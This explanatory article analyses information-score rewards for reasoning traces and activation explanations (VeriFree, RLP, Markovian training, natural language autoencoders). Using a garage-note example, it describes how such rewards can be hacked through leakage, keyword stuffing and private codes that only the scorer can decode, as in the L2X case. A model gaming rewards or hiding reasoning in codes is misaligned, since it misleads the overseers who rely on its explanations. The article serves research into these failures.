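# What happens when explanations are optimized against information scores computed by a language model

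## How a language model scores an explanation

An information score rates an explanation by how much it helps a language model predict something else. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so it can also assign a probability to a whole answer, with or without an explanation in front of it. An explanation scores well if it makes the right answer more likely. Because no person has to grade the explanations, it is practical to compute scores for every sample in a training run, and researchers now use them as training rewards as well as measurements.

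An explanation can be the reasoning trace a model writes before its answer, an account of how another model behaves, or a description of an activation, which is a vector of numbers computed inside a network. Each case involves an *explainer*, the model that writes the explanation; a *scorer*, the model whose predictions produce the score; and a *target*, which is what the scorer has to predict.

Suppose every car that will not start at a garage has either a flat battery or a failed starter motor. A mechanic looks at one of these cars and writes a note. A colleague who has not seen the car reads the note and gives a probability for each fault. The mechanic is the explainer, the colleague is the scorer and the fault is the target. Before reading the note, the colleague gives a flat battery a 50% probability. After reading that the headlights are dim, the colleague raises it to 80%. If the battery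 is flat, the note helped by raising the probability of the correct fault.

### Log-probability, entropy and mutual information

A language model gives the probability of a long answer as a product of the probabilities of its tokens. Scores use logarithms because they turn this product into a sum. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) describes how to compute a score that rates one text, such as a peer review, by how well it predicts another. The model receives the first text and the opening of the second, and the probability it assigns to the second text's next token is recorded. That token is then added to the opening, and the step is repeated until the second text ends. The whole process is then repeated without the first text.

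With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. The log-probability of the flat battery is −0.69 before the note and −0.22 after it, so the note scores 0.47 nats. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) interprets a negative log-probability as the length of the message an efficient code would need to transmit the answer to someone who already knows the probabilities the scorer assigns, so a good explanation shortens the message.

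The *entropy* of the target, H(Y), is the average of −log p(y), where p is the true probability. It measures how surprising the fault is, on average, to someone who knows the true frequencies but nothing about the particular car. Two equally common faults have an entropy of 0.69 nats. If nine cars in ten had flat batteries, the entropy would be only 0.33 nats, because the fault would be easier to predict.

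*Mutual information*, I(Y;Z), is the average fall in the entropy of the target Y from learning the explanation Z. Suppose half the notes report dim headlights, and 80% of those cars have flat batteries, while the other half report bright headlights, and 80% of those cars have failed starters. Reading the note lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.50 nats on average, so the mutual information is 0.19 nats. *Pointwise* mutual information is the same quantity for a single case, log p(y|z) − log p(y). It is 0.47 when the headlights are dim and the battery is flat, and −0.92 when the headlights are dim but the starter has failed, because the note made the actual fault seem less likely. Weighted 80 to 20, these values average 0.19, and the true average is never negative.

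The mutual information between a text and its label does not depend on who is reading the text. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) gives the example of encrypting a sentence, which leaves its mutual information with its label unchanged but makes it harder for a model to use. The paper builds on *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which defines *usable* information as how much a limited family of predictors can improve its predictions by using the text. A language model's scores are closer to usable information, because they depend on what that particular model can extract.

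### A floor under the true information

Nobody knows the true probabilities p for natural language, so every practical score puts the scorer's probabilities, q, in their place. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, showed what survives the swap. For any scorer whatsoever,

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|z)

The true information equals H(Y) plus the average of log p(y|z). Replacing p with the scorer's probabilities q lowers this by the average of log p(y|z) − log q(y|z), which is a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so the score equals the true information only if the scorer's probabilities are the true ones, and otherwise understates it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*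 (2025) also shows this in a compact version of the proof.

In the garage example, a colleague who interprets the headlights correctly gets the full 0.19 nats. An overconfident colleague, who draws a conclusion from the headlights with 95% confidence when 80% is justified, gets 0.05. One who ignores the notes and always answers 50-50 gets zero.

The explainer can't affect which faults occur, so the entropy H(Y) is constant during training, and raising the scorer's average log-probability raises the bound by the same amount. This is the formal basis for likelihood rewards, which train a model to produce reasoning that makes a reference answer more likely. Barber and Agakov's algorithm alternates between improving the encoder (here the explainer) with the decoder (the scorer) held fixed, and refitting the decoder with the encoder held fixed. *Learning to Explain* (2018) applied a bound of this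 type to explanation with L2X, a method that trains an explainer to pick out the input features that matter most for a model's output.

A high value on the bound proves that the explanations carry a lot of information about the target, but it doesn't prove much else. For example, a note that reads "it's the battery" can carry all the information about which part failed without giving any reason for the diagnosis.

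### What the score pays when the scorer supplies the baseline

Converting an average log-probability into an amount of information requires knowing H(Y), which is easy to calculate when Y is one of two faults but infeasible when Y is a paragraph of text. McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved a limit that shows the difficulty in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. If a method guarantees a lower bound on mutual information with high confidence, from N samples and with no assumptions about the data, it will almost never return more than 2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 33 nats for a million samples.

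The usual way out is to let the scorer provide the baseline too. The score is then log q(y|z) − log q(y), the log-probability of the target with the explanation minus its log-probability without. Xu and colleagues compute their score like this, and Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, train on a version of it, rewarding a model for short thoughts that make the next token of ordinary text likelier. They prove that the average reward for a thought equals the reduction in the scorer's cross-entropy, meaning its average negative log-probability on real data. That is correct. But a reduction in a scorer's cross-entropy is a different thing from information, and the difference has an exact form:

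average of [log q(y|z) − log q(y)] = I(Y;Z) + KL(p(y) ‖ q(y)) − average of KL(p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z))

The equation follows from writing log q(y|z) as log p(y|z) minus log(p(y|z)/q(y|z)), doing the same for log q(y), subtracting and taking averages. The first term on the right is the true information. The second, the *prior error*, is the error in the scorer's predictions before it has any explanation. The last, the *reading error*, is the error in its predictions once it has the explanation. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) derives the two corrections separately, showing that prior error raises the score and reading error lowers the score relative to the true information.

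Because the errors push the score in opposite directions, it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true information. McAllester and Stratos make the same point about this difference of cross-entropies, but they still recommend it as an estimator, with some experimental support. However, they fit both models to the data as closely as possible, whereas an off-the-shelf scorer is used with whatever probabilities it already assigns. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), which rewards a reasoning trace for making a target image likelier, equates its average reward with conditional mutual information (mutual information given the surrounding context) and concludes that the average cannot be negative. That holds only if the scorer's probabilities are the true ones. For example, a colleague who starts at a correct 50-50 and then treats the headlights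 as 99% proof has an average score of −0.24 nats.

Errors in the prior have the opposite effect. Suppose the two faults are equally common, but the colleague wrongly believes that nine cars in ten have a flat battery. The mechanic writes "Both faults are equally common here" on every note. The sentence carries no information about any particular car, but the colleague believes it and changes the probabilities from 90-10 to 50-50. When the battery is flat, the sentence scores −0.59 nats, because the colleague had thought a flat battery more likely before reading it. When the starter has failed, it scores 1.61 nats. The average is 0.51 nats, about three quarters of the information needed to identify which of the two equally common faults a car has.

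The table gives the score, in nats, for several ways of writing notes to this colleague. The scores for the headlight notes and the notes that name the fault are calculated on the assumption that the colleague ends up with the correct probabilities.

| What the mechanic writes | True information | Prior error | Reading error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
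| "Both faults are equally common here", on every car | 0 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Whether the headlights are dim or bright | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.70 |
| "Both faults are equally common here", only on cars with a failed starter | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The name of the fault | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0 | 1.20 |

*Leakage* is raising the score by stating or hinting at the answer instead of giving reasons for it. Improving the scorer will not remove leakage, because in the decomposition it raises the true information, not the scorer's error.

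*Keyword stuffing* means raising the score with topical words or labels that shift the scorer's prediction without explaining anything. If the mechanic ends every note with "solenoid, relay, starter wiring", the colleague thinks of starters more often, and their predictions move closer to the true frequencies. The true information is zero, but the reading error shrinks, so the score can rise at most to the size of the prior error. If the mechanic adds the words only when the starter has failed, the stuffing is also leakage.

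A *private code* is a use of words that the scorer can decode but an outside reader either cannot decode or takes to mean something else. The reading error is then small for the scorer and large for everyone else. The fourth row of the table is close to a private code. When the mechanic writes the sentence about frequencies only in notes on cars with failed starters, its presence reveals the fault, though the words have nothing to do with this car. A colleague who has seen enough notes to spot the pattern gets the full benefit, and the score rises to 1.20. A colleague who takes the sentence at face value gets only part of that benefit, and the car's owner still learns nothing from the note. Something like this happened with L2X, which trains its explainer and scorer together. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports that when L2X selected a single pixel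 from each image of a handwritten digit, the scorer named the digit with 96% accuracy. One pixel cannot show which digit it belongs to. The explainer had itself classified the image and passed on the result through its choice of pixel.

A better baseline accounts for the 0.51 nats when the score is used for measurement, but it doesn't remove the incentive in training. Ethayarajh and colleagues fit one model to the labels with the text and another to the labels with the text blanked out, so the baseline matches the real frequencies and a text unrelated to the label scores zero. An explainer in training responds to differences between scores, which changing the baseline alone doesn't affect. Against the true entropy, the empty note scores −0.51 and the sentence about frequencies scores 0, so writing the sentence still gains 0.51 nats. The incentive disappears only when the scorer predicts the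 correct frequencies before it receives any explanation.

### From score to training reward

In reinforcement learning, the explainer writes an explanation, the scorer returns a number, and an update makes high-scoring text more probable. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several outputs for the same question (64 in that work). Training subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the *advantage*, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as measuring an output relative to its peers. If four notes about one car score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 nats, their advantages are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. The update makes every token of the fourth note more likely, regardless of which words raised its score.

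Group-relative training subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. All the notes about one car share the same baseline, log q(y), so it cancels, and a log-ratio reward gives the same updates as a plain log-probability reward. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compute their baseline with a slowly updated average of the model's earlier weights, and describe the lag as a guard against degenerate strategies. But in their published algorithm, every thought at a given position has the same baseline, so it drops out of the advantage. Viteri and colleagues subtract a frozen model's score, which cancels in the same way. The baseline therefore matters for reporting and for comparing questions, but it does not protect the reward from anything in the table.

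Most such training adds a *KL penalty*, which keeps the explainer's word choices close to those of an earlier version of itself. *DeepSeekMath* adds it directly to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04, while older methods subtract it from the reward at each token. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result that if such training reached its optimum, each output's original probability would be multiplied by e^(reward/coefficient) and the probabilities rescaled to sum to one. With a coefficient of 0.1, an extra nat of reward makes an output about 22,000 times likelier relative to the rest. The penalty therefore discourages strange text without ruling it out. Viteri and colleagues accept that a sufficiently powerful explainer could in principle hide a code in its reasoning, and they rely on the penalty and the ordinary tendencies of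 gradient descent to make plain language the easier solution.

*Reward hacking* occurs when training finds outputs that raise the reward but lower what the reward was meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define it through the gap between a true objective that nobody can compute and the computable proxy used in training. They tie it to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here the proxy is the information score, and the objective is an explanation that gives a reader real grounds for the answer. Wang and colleagues also warn that when the evaluator and model adapt to each other during training, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. This warning is especially relevant to methods that train the scorer alongside the explainer.

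Scoring a fixed set of explanations is much safer than training against the score. When the texts are fixed, the scorer's mistakes affect the average only as often as the texts happen to trigger them, but training changes the texts. For example, the sentence about frequencies scores 1.61 nats on every car with a failed starter and −0.59 on every car with a flat battery. No mechanic would think of including it for only some cars, but training that rewards notes one at a time will push the explainer to include it only when the starter has failed, provided the explainer can tell the cars apart. The average then rises from 0.51 to 0.80 nats, which is more than the honest note about headlights scores.

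Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simple model of the same problem. In it, one output in a thousand is bad, with a true value of −1 against 0 for the rest, but an automatic judge wrongly gives the bad ones +1. The judge's mean squared error on ordinary samples is only 0.004, yet under the optimum described above, with a coefficient of 0.1, bad outputs make up about 96% of what the trained model writes. Checking the judge on more ordinary samples helps little, since hardly any of them contain the mistake. In experiments on clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the team corrected the judge with expert labels before training. Reward hacking persisted when they labelled the original model's typical outputs, but fell when they labelled the kinds of outputs that training was likely to produce.

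## The case for rewarding reasoning that makes the answer likelier

Reinforcement learning has improved reasoning most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer, and the program returns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Few questions in law, medicine or history have answers a program can check, and even in mathematics the program has to recognise 8/5 and 1.6 as the same number. A second language model can check the answers instead, but Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* that this requires a strong model, uses extra memory and gives the model being trained something new to exploit.

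A likelihood reward doesn't require a grader. After the model writes its reasoning, the training program inserts the dataset's reference answer in place of the model's own and records the probability the model assigns to it. This takes one pass through the network. The same model usually writes the reasoning and scores it, so there is no second model to build or store.

A likelihood reward also gives finer feedback than a checker. If a model writes eight traces for a hard question and all eight lead to wrong answers, a checker gives each of them 0, and the model learns nothing from the question under group-relative training. A likelihood reward still scores a trace that nearly reached the answer above one that made no progress. It also works on any text with a known continuation, such as a proof, a story or a web page. In a study from Meta, *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM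 Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) add that pretraining already maximises the log-probability of ordinary text. One objective could therefore cover both pretraining and training on reasoning.

### Five forms of the reward

Write x for the question, z for the trace, y for the reference answer and q(y|x,z) for the probability that the model gives the reference answer after reading both. The simplest reward is this probability, which Zhou and colleagues use in a method called VeriFree:

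VeriFree: q(y|x,z)

VeriFree rewards a reasoning trace with the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer after that trace. If only one wording of the answer counts as correct, this probability equals the average 0/1 reward that the trace would earn. Suppose the probability is 30%. A checker that marks one sampled answer returns 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree returns 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that both methods give the same average update and that VeriFree's updates are never noisier.

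Long answers have tiny probabilities, however, and Zhou and colleagues train only on answers of fewer than seven tokens. Taking the logarithm solves this problem:

Log-probability reward: log q(y|x,z)

Raising an answer's probability from 1% to 2% now earns 0.69 nats, as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, avoid products altogether by averaging the probabilities of the answer's individual tokens. They then subtract the same average computed without any trace, and limit the result to between 0 and 1:

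RLPR: mean of q(yₜ|x,z,earlier answer tokens) − the same mean without z

They chose the mean because a product is too sensitive to one unlikely token, such as a synonym the model would not have picked. The table compares the three quantities on a longer answer and on their example of a three-token answer, which has one unlikely token and two with probabilities of 70% and 90%.

| Quantity | First of three tokens rises from 1% to 5% | All 100 tokens rise from 50% to 55% |
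|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.006 to 0.032 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ to 1 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Log-probability | −5.07 to −3.46 | −69.3 to −59.8 |
| Mean token probability | 0.54 to 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.55 |

The baseline would normally cancel in group-relative training, but RLPR's lower limit sets the reward to 0 for every trace that does worse than no trace. A slightly harmful trace therefore gets the same reward as a very harmful one.

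JEPO, the method of Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, starts from a different goal, the model's overall chance of producing the reference answer across all the traces it might write. The log-probability reward understates the logarithm of that chance. If one trace gives the answer 90% and another gives it 10%, the overall chance is 50%, and its logarithm is −0.69. The average of the two logarithms is −1.20. JEPO therefore takes the logarithm after averaging over a group of n traces:

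JEPO: log [(1/n) × sum of q(y|x,zᵢ) over the group]

With one trace, this is the log-probability reward, and as n grows it approaches the true value. Each trace's advantage is the group's score minus the score of the group without that trace. In the example, the good trace gets +1.61 and the bad one gets −0.59. Under the plain log-probability reward, with the other trace as the baseline, they would get +2.20 and −2.20. JEPO thus penalizes a trace less when it fails while others succeed.

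For RLP, which works on ordinary text, x is the text so far and the target is the next token:

RLP: log q(next token|x,z) − log q̄(next token|x)

Here q̄ comes from the slowly updated baseline model, whose weights keep 99.9% of their old value at each step.

The methods also differ in what their updates change. The log-probability methods usually also train the model directly on the reference answer that follows each trace. Zhou and colleagues object to this, using the example of a trace that arrives at 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. Training on the answer with full weight teaches the model to write 6 after reasoning that leads to 7. VeriFree weights this part of the update by the answer's probability, so a bad trace contributes little. RLP updates only the tokens of the thought.

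In all five methods, the model writes the trace from x alone. The trace therefore contains no information about the answer that x did not already contain, and the true-information term in the decomposition of the score is zero once the scorer has read x. A log-ratio score such as RLP's is then entirely prior error minus reading error. It measures how much better the scorer predicts the answer from the question and trace than from the question alone. Advocates of these rewards see this improvement as the purpose of reasoning. The sum 47 + 35 + 58 already determines its total, for example, but a model may need to write the running totals to find it. However, keyword stuffing raises the score through the same two terms, so the size of a gain can't be used to tell whether reasoning or keyword stuffing produced it.

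### Accuracy and perplexity

The early results for individual methods were good. Zhou and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test across many subjects, up from 59.8% before training. Training in which a model marked the answers reached 65.9%, though it scored 0.1 points higher than their method on the smallest model. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions and averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based checker and 52.0% for a specially trained marker. VeriFree averaged 49.4% when they reproduced it.

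Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the rewards under the same conditions. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on DeepScaleR, a larger set of math problems. The table shows accuracy when the model always picks the most likely next token (greedy), accuracy when it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampled), and *perplexity*, the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token of the reference answer. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 is equivalent, on average, to choosing between two equally likely tokens. The last column shows results for ordinary fine-tuning on the answers, with no reasoning trace.

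| Model and data | Measure | 0/1 reward | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | Greedy (%) | 42.7 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 | 14.4 |
| | Sampled (%) | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 34.7 | 10.0 |
| | Perplexity | 13.9 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, MATH | Greedy (%) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 18.3 |
| | Sampled (%) | 55.4 | 53.3 | 47.3 | 44.2 | 12.0 |
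| | Perplexity | 8.3 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | Greedy (%) | 28.6 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 32.4 | 9.9 |
| | Sampled (%) | 28.5 | 28.5 | 21.7 | 18.0 | 5.1 |
| | Perplexity | 16.9 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Greedy (%) | 38.3 | 38.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 | 11.5 |
| | Sampled (%) | 38.6 | 36.8 | 28.8 | 25.8 | 6.5 |
| | Perplexity | 34.9 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The rewards give nearly the same greedy accuracy, and most of the differences are too small to interpret with only two training runs per setting. This supports the advocates' main claim that training without a checker loses little or nothing on problems that a program can check. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) reports the same tie on seven mathematics and science benchmarks, with 31.5% for both the 0/1 and the log-probability reward. On four general-knowledge benchmarks, the log-probability reward gave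 36.4%, compared with 34.6% for the 0/1 reward.

The large differences are in perplexity and sampled accuracy, and they follow from the reward formulas. In the garage example, 80% of cars with dim headlights have flat batteries. A colleague rewarded with the probability given to the actual fault does best by claiming certainty, which earns 0.80 on average, while an honest 80% earns 0.68. Under a log-probability reward, certainty earns minus infinity whenever the starter has failed, so the honest 80% is the best answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain their results in similar terms, saying that models trained on log-probability keep some probability on every plausible answer and so are rarely confidently wrong. This lowers perplexity, but it also reduces accuracy by 9 to 14 points when answers are sampled, because sampling sometimes draws one of the alternatives.

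The comparison with the no-trace column is more useful for judging the traces. The no-trace model was fine-tuned, so it could learn the answers' usual form and frequency. This removes much of the error that an untrained baseline's poor prior would leave in the score. The models trained on log-probability still do better, by 0.17 to 0.25 nats per answer token. So the traces themselves help these models predict the answer, though the gain could come from reasoning steps or from a line that contains the result.

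Advocates most need these rewards for long answers, where the evidence is weaker. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the same models on proofs and on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with mostly long answers. The plain probability reward barely improved perplexity on the proofs, as expected when every reward is close to zero and the training subtracts a group average without rescaling by the group's spread. The log-probability reward lowered Llama's perplexity on the proofs from 3.62 to 3.04. However, fine-tuning with no trace also reached 3.04, and the trained traces had shrunk to almost nothing, so the reasoning contributed nothing measurable. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO eventually overtook fine-tuning on proofs, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that it did so with about ten times as much training.

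Creative writing is an even harder test, since a good story can share almost no words with the reference. In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) reward a trace in two ways. The first ranks it against the other traces in its group by how likely the reference text is given the trace and the finished response. The second counts how often the reference became likelier after the model reconsidered, as marked by words such as "wait". To discourage reward hacking, the count ignores the size of each gain, and each further reconsideration adds less reward. Llama 3.1 8B's average score on their benchmarks rose from 18.5 to 41.0. However, the model had first learned from 20,000 traces written with a larger model's help, and language models graded the stories, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward.

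### Rewarding thoughts during pretraining

Hatamizadeh and colleagues moved the reward from the end of training to the last stage of pretraining. Their method, RLP, chose one random position in each document, had the model write 16 thoughts there and scored each one. A billion tokens of RLP training raised the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average over a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%. Continued ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it to 30.9%. After identical further training, the RLP model scored 42.5%, the model with continued pretraining scored 39.9% and the original scored 39.3%.

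Writing thoughts takes far more computation than reading text, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared the methods using equal amounts of computation. On a slightly different average, RLP with 170 million tokens scored 43.4%, compared with 38.0% for ordinary pretraining with 6 billion tokens. RLP also worked without a collection of reasoning problems. Training on web pages alone raised the average to 42.1%, from 34.2% for the untrained model. This is the best evidence for the claim that RLP works on any text with a known continuation.

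In the main result, the average score of Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. After further training of both versions, the new version's lead was much smaller, 68.1% to 65.3%, and the original model scored higher on the science tests with sampled answers, 66.9% to 64.8%. Much of the first gap therefore probably came from a habit of reasoning before answering, which later training would have taught anyway.

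RLP trains without a KL penalty because adding one slightly lowered accuracy. VeriFree also omits the penalty. In both methods, the only thing keeping the wording of the reasoning traces close to ordinary language is that training starts from a model that already writes it.

### Answering from the trace alone

A model that can see the question while it answers may ignore its own trace. Viteri and colleagues remove that possibility in a method they call *Markovian* training, after processes whose next step depends only on the current state. The model reads the question and writes a trace of limited length. The question is then deleted, and the model has to predict the answer from the trace alone. The reward compares the result with that of a frozen copy of the original model, which writes and reads its own trace z′:

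Markovian reward: log q(y|z) − log q′(y|z′)

When the scorer isn't given the question, the trace has to carry real information about the answer, because the scorer has no other source.

The update makes high-scoring traces more likely, trains the same network to predict the answer better from the trace, and applies a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on school word problems (GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP), science questions (ARC-Challenge), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and sums of fifteen numbers. In the last column, the model was trained the same way but could see the question while answering.

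| Task | Before training | Markovian | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Fifteen-number sums | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Removing the question lowers accuracy by 3.6 points on average, with most of the drop on MMLU. Ordinary training can therefore produce traces that are enough to answer from. Part of the improvement over the untrained model comes from learning to finish within the token limit, which was 100 on GSM8K and 50 on ARC-Challenge. In one published example, the task is to find how much more a 120-pound frog weighs than one a tenth its weight. The untrained model's trace stops after setting up the equation, while the trained model's trace divides, subtracts and arrives at 108. Training the network as a scorer raised average accuracy over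 the five tasks from 62.0% to 66.6%, but it did not help on GSM8K, where accuracy was 62.2% without it.

To test whether the model depends on its trace, Viteri and colleagues damaged traces by deleting tokens, replacing characters, replacing digits, and cutting text from the front or the back. They applied each kind of damage to between 20% and 100% of the trace. When the task was to continue a Wikipedia article, the Markovian model lost on average 0.60 nats more than the model that could see the original text, and the gap grew from 0.24 nats at the lightest damage to 0.98 at the heaviest. On the question tasks, the Markovian model lost on average 8.9 percentage points more accuracy than the other model. The difference was 25 points on ARC-Challenge and about 5 on GSM8K, but on the sums the Markovian model lost slightly less than the other model.

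These results confirm that the Markovian model uses the trace, but this was almost inevitable, because it has lost its only source while the other model still has the question. The results do not show which part of the trace it uses, since deleting "the answer is 108" would be as damaging as deleting a proof. On ARC-Challenge, the Markovian model lost 44 more points than its counterpart when the trace was cut from the front, but only 7 more when it was cut from the back. This pattern would be expected if traces named their choice in the opening words, although traces that began with their strongest reason could also produce it.

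Viteri and colleagues have a good reply for hard problems, where a model cannot state an answer it has not worked out. An 8-billion-parameter model cannot add fifteen numbers while reading them, so it has to write the running totals. Replacing 20% of a trace's characters makes about half of the correct answers wrong. On such problems, rewarding a correct final answer indirectly rewards the work before it. The reply fails where the model can recognise the answer at once, as it may on many multiple-choice questions. Viteri and colleagues accept that the model could decide first and write a plausible trace afterwards, and they do not claim that traces reflect its internal computation.

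### What transfer to other models rules out

If training had taught Llama to write its reasoning in a private code, other models should be unable to use that reasoning to predict the answers. Viteri and colleagues tested this by giving Llama's GSM8K traces to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2. As Llama trained, its traces helped all three models predict the answers better, as they did Llama itself. Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and is far weaker than the others, could not decode sophisticated hidden messages, so the traces must carry their reasoning in natural language.

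The test rules out the possibility that Llama's gains came entirely from a code or an error peculiar to its own weights, since the other models would not then have improved. But it doesn't establish the conclusion about reasoning, because a plainly stated answer would help the other models too. The published examples of trained traces include such statements. The frog trace ends by saying that the largest frog weighs 108 more pounds, and a trace for a fifteen-number sum includes "The answer is 761". After that sentence, GPT-2 can assign 761 a higher probability by copying a recent number, without doing any arithmetic, so it would improve just as much if every earlier step were nonsense. Deleting all statements of the final answer and scoring the traces again would show whether the gains come from the reasoning or the stated answer, but Viteri and colleagues do not report such a test.

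A model trained on GSM8K has little reason to develop a private code, because the reward does not penalise stating the answer openly. The Wikipedia task is a better test, because the model has not seen the continuation and cannot copy it into the trace. Viteri and colleagues trained Mistral on this task and found that Llama could also use its traces. But the scorer has not seen the start of the article, so a trace can help it by repeating some of that text. One published trace, written by Llama for an article on cell death, does little more than repeat the text.

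Transfer also doesn't rule out codes that many models can use. Language models are trained on similar text and share many associations, so a list of topical words that shifts Llama's prediction will probably shift Mistral's in the same direction. The curves would rise together even if part of Llama's improvement depended on wording that helps only Llama, so a joint rise doesn't show that the other models gain as much as Llama does. Viteri and colleagues leave it to future studies with human readers to test whether a person can follow the traces.

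## The case for explanations from which activations can be rebuilt

A likelihood reward needs a reference answer, which many datasets supply, but none exists for what an activation means. As a language model reads, each layer produces an activation for every token, a vector of several thousand numbers that carries what the model has computed about the text so far. A researcher can record this vector exactly, but nobody knows the correct English description of it, so there are no reference descriptions to train a describer on or grade it against.

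In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this problem by making the activation itself the target. One model describes the activation in English, and a second tries to rebuild it from the description alone. They call the pair a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). Their employer, Anthropic, argues in its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, because nobody knows what an activation encodes and so nobody can check the description directly.

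The main alternative is an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations. It has to be trained on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction told the model to do. The researcher also has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian might guess from the question, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so without being asked about it.

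Demand for such tools is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People can learn less from a model's reasoning traces when it writes down less of its reasoning.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

An NLA starts from three copies of one language model. The *target model* stays frozen and supplies activations from a single layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.

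The explainer, called the *verbalizer*, has a prompt that asks for four or five short snippets describing a vector and contains a placeholder token. A model normally converts each token it reads into a vector before processing it. The program replaces the placeholder's vector with the activation, rescaled to a fixed length. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time.

The scorer, called the *reconstructor*, is a copy of the model cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt, and the program takes its activation at the last token. Because this activation comes from processing a description rather than the original text, a learned matrix and a constant vector convert it into an estimate of the target. As in Markovian training, the scorer is given only the explanation, not the original text.

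Plain copies of the model don't train well as the verbalizer and reconstructor, because the model has not been trained to take a mid-network activation in place of a word and outputs nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 for the features of the text that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They give Opus the text but not the activation. They then train the verbalizer to write Opus's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. They acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" by asking Opus to imagine another model's internal processing, and that this introduces unknown biases.

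Joint training follows. For each activation h, the verbalizer writes a description z, the reconstructor turns it into a vector ĥ(z), and the reward is minus the squared distance between the two vectors:

reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

For openly available models, the team updates the verbalizer with group-relative training. In the same step, they use ordinary regression to train the reconstructor to produce vectors closer to the originals. This is Barber and Agakov's scheme, except that it updates the encoder and decoder together instead of in turn.

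A KL penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to that of its warm-started version, because some early runs without a warm start produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Since the activations come from longer texts, a length limit of under 500 tokens stops the verbalizer from copying out everything the target model read. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained smaller NLAs on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01 and a limit of 150 tokens.

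### Squared error as an information score

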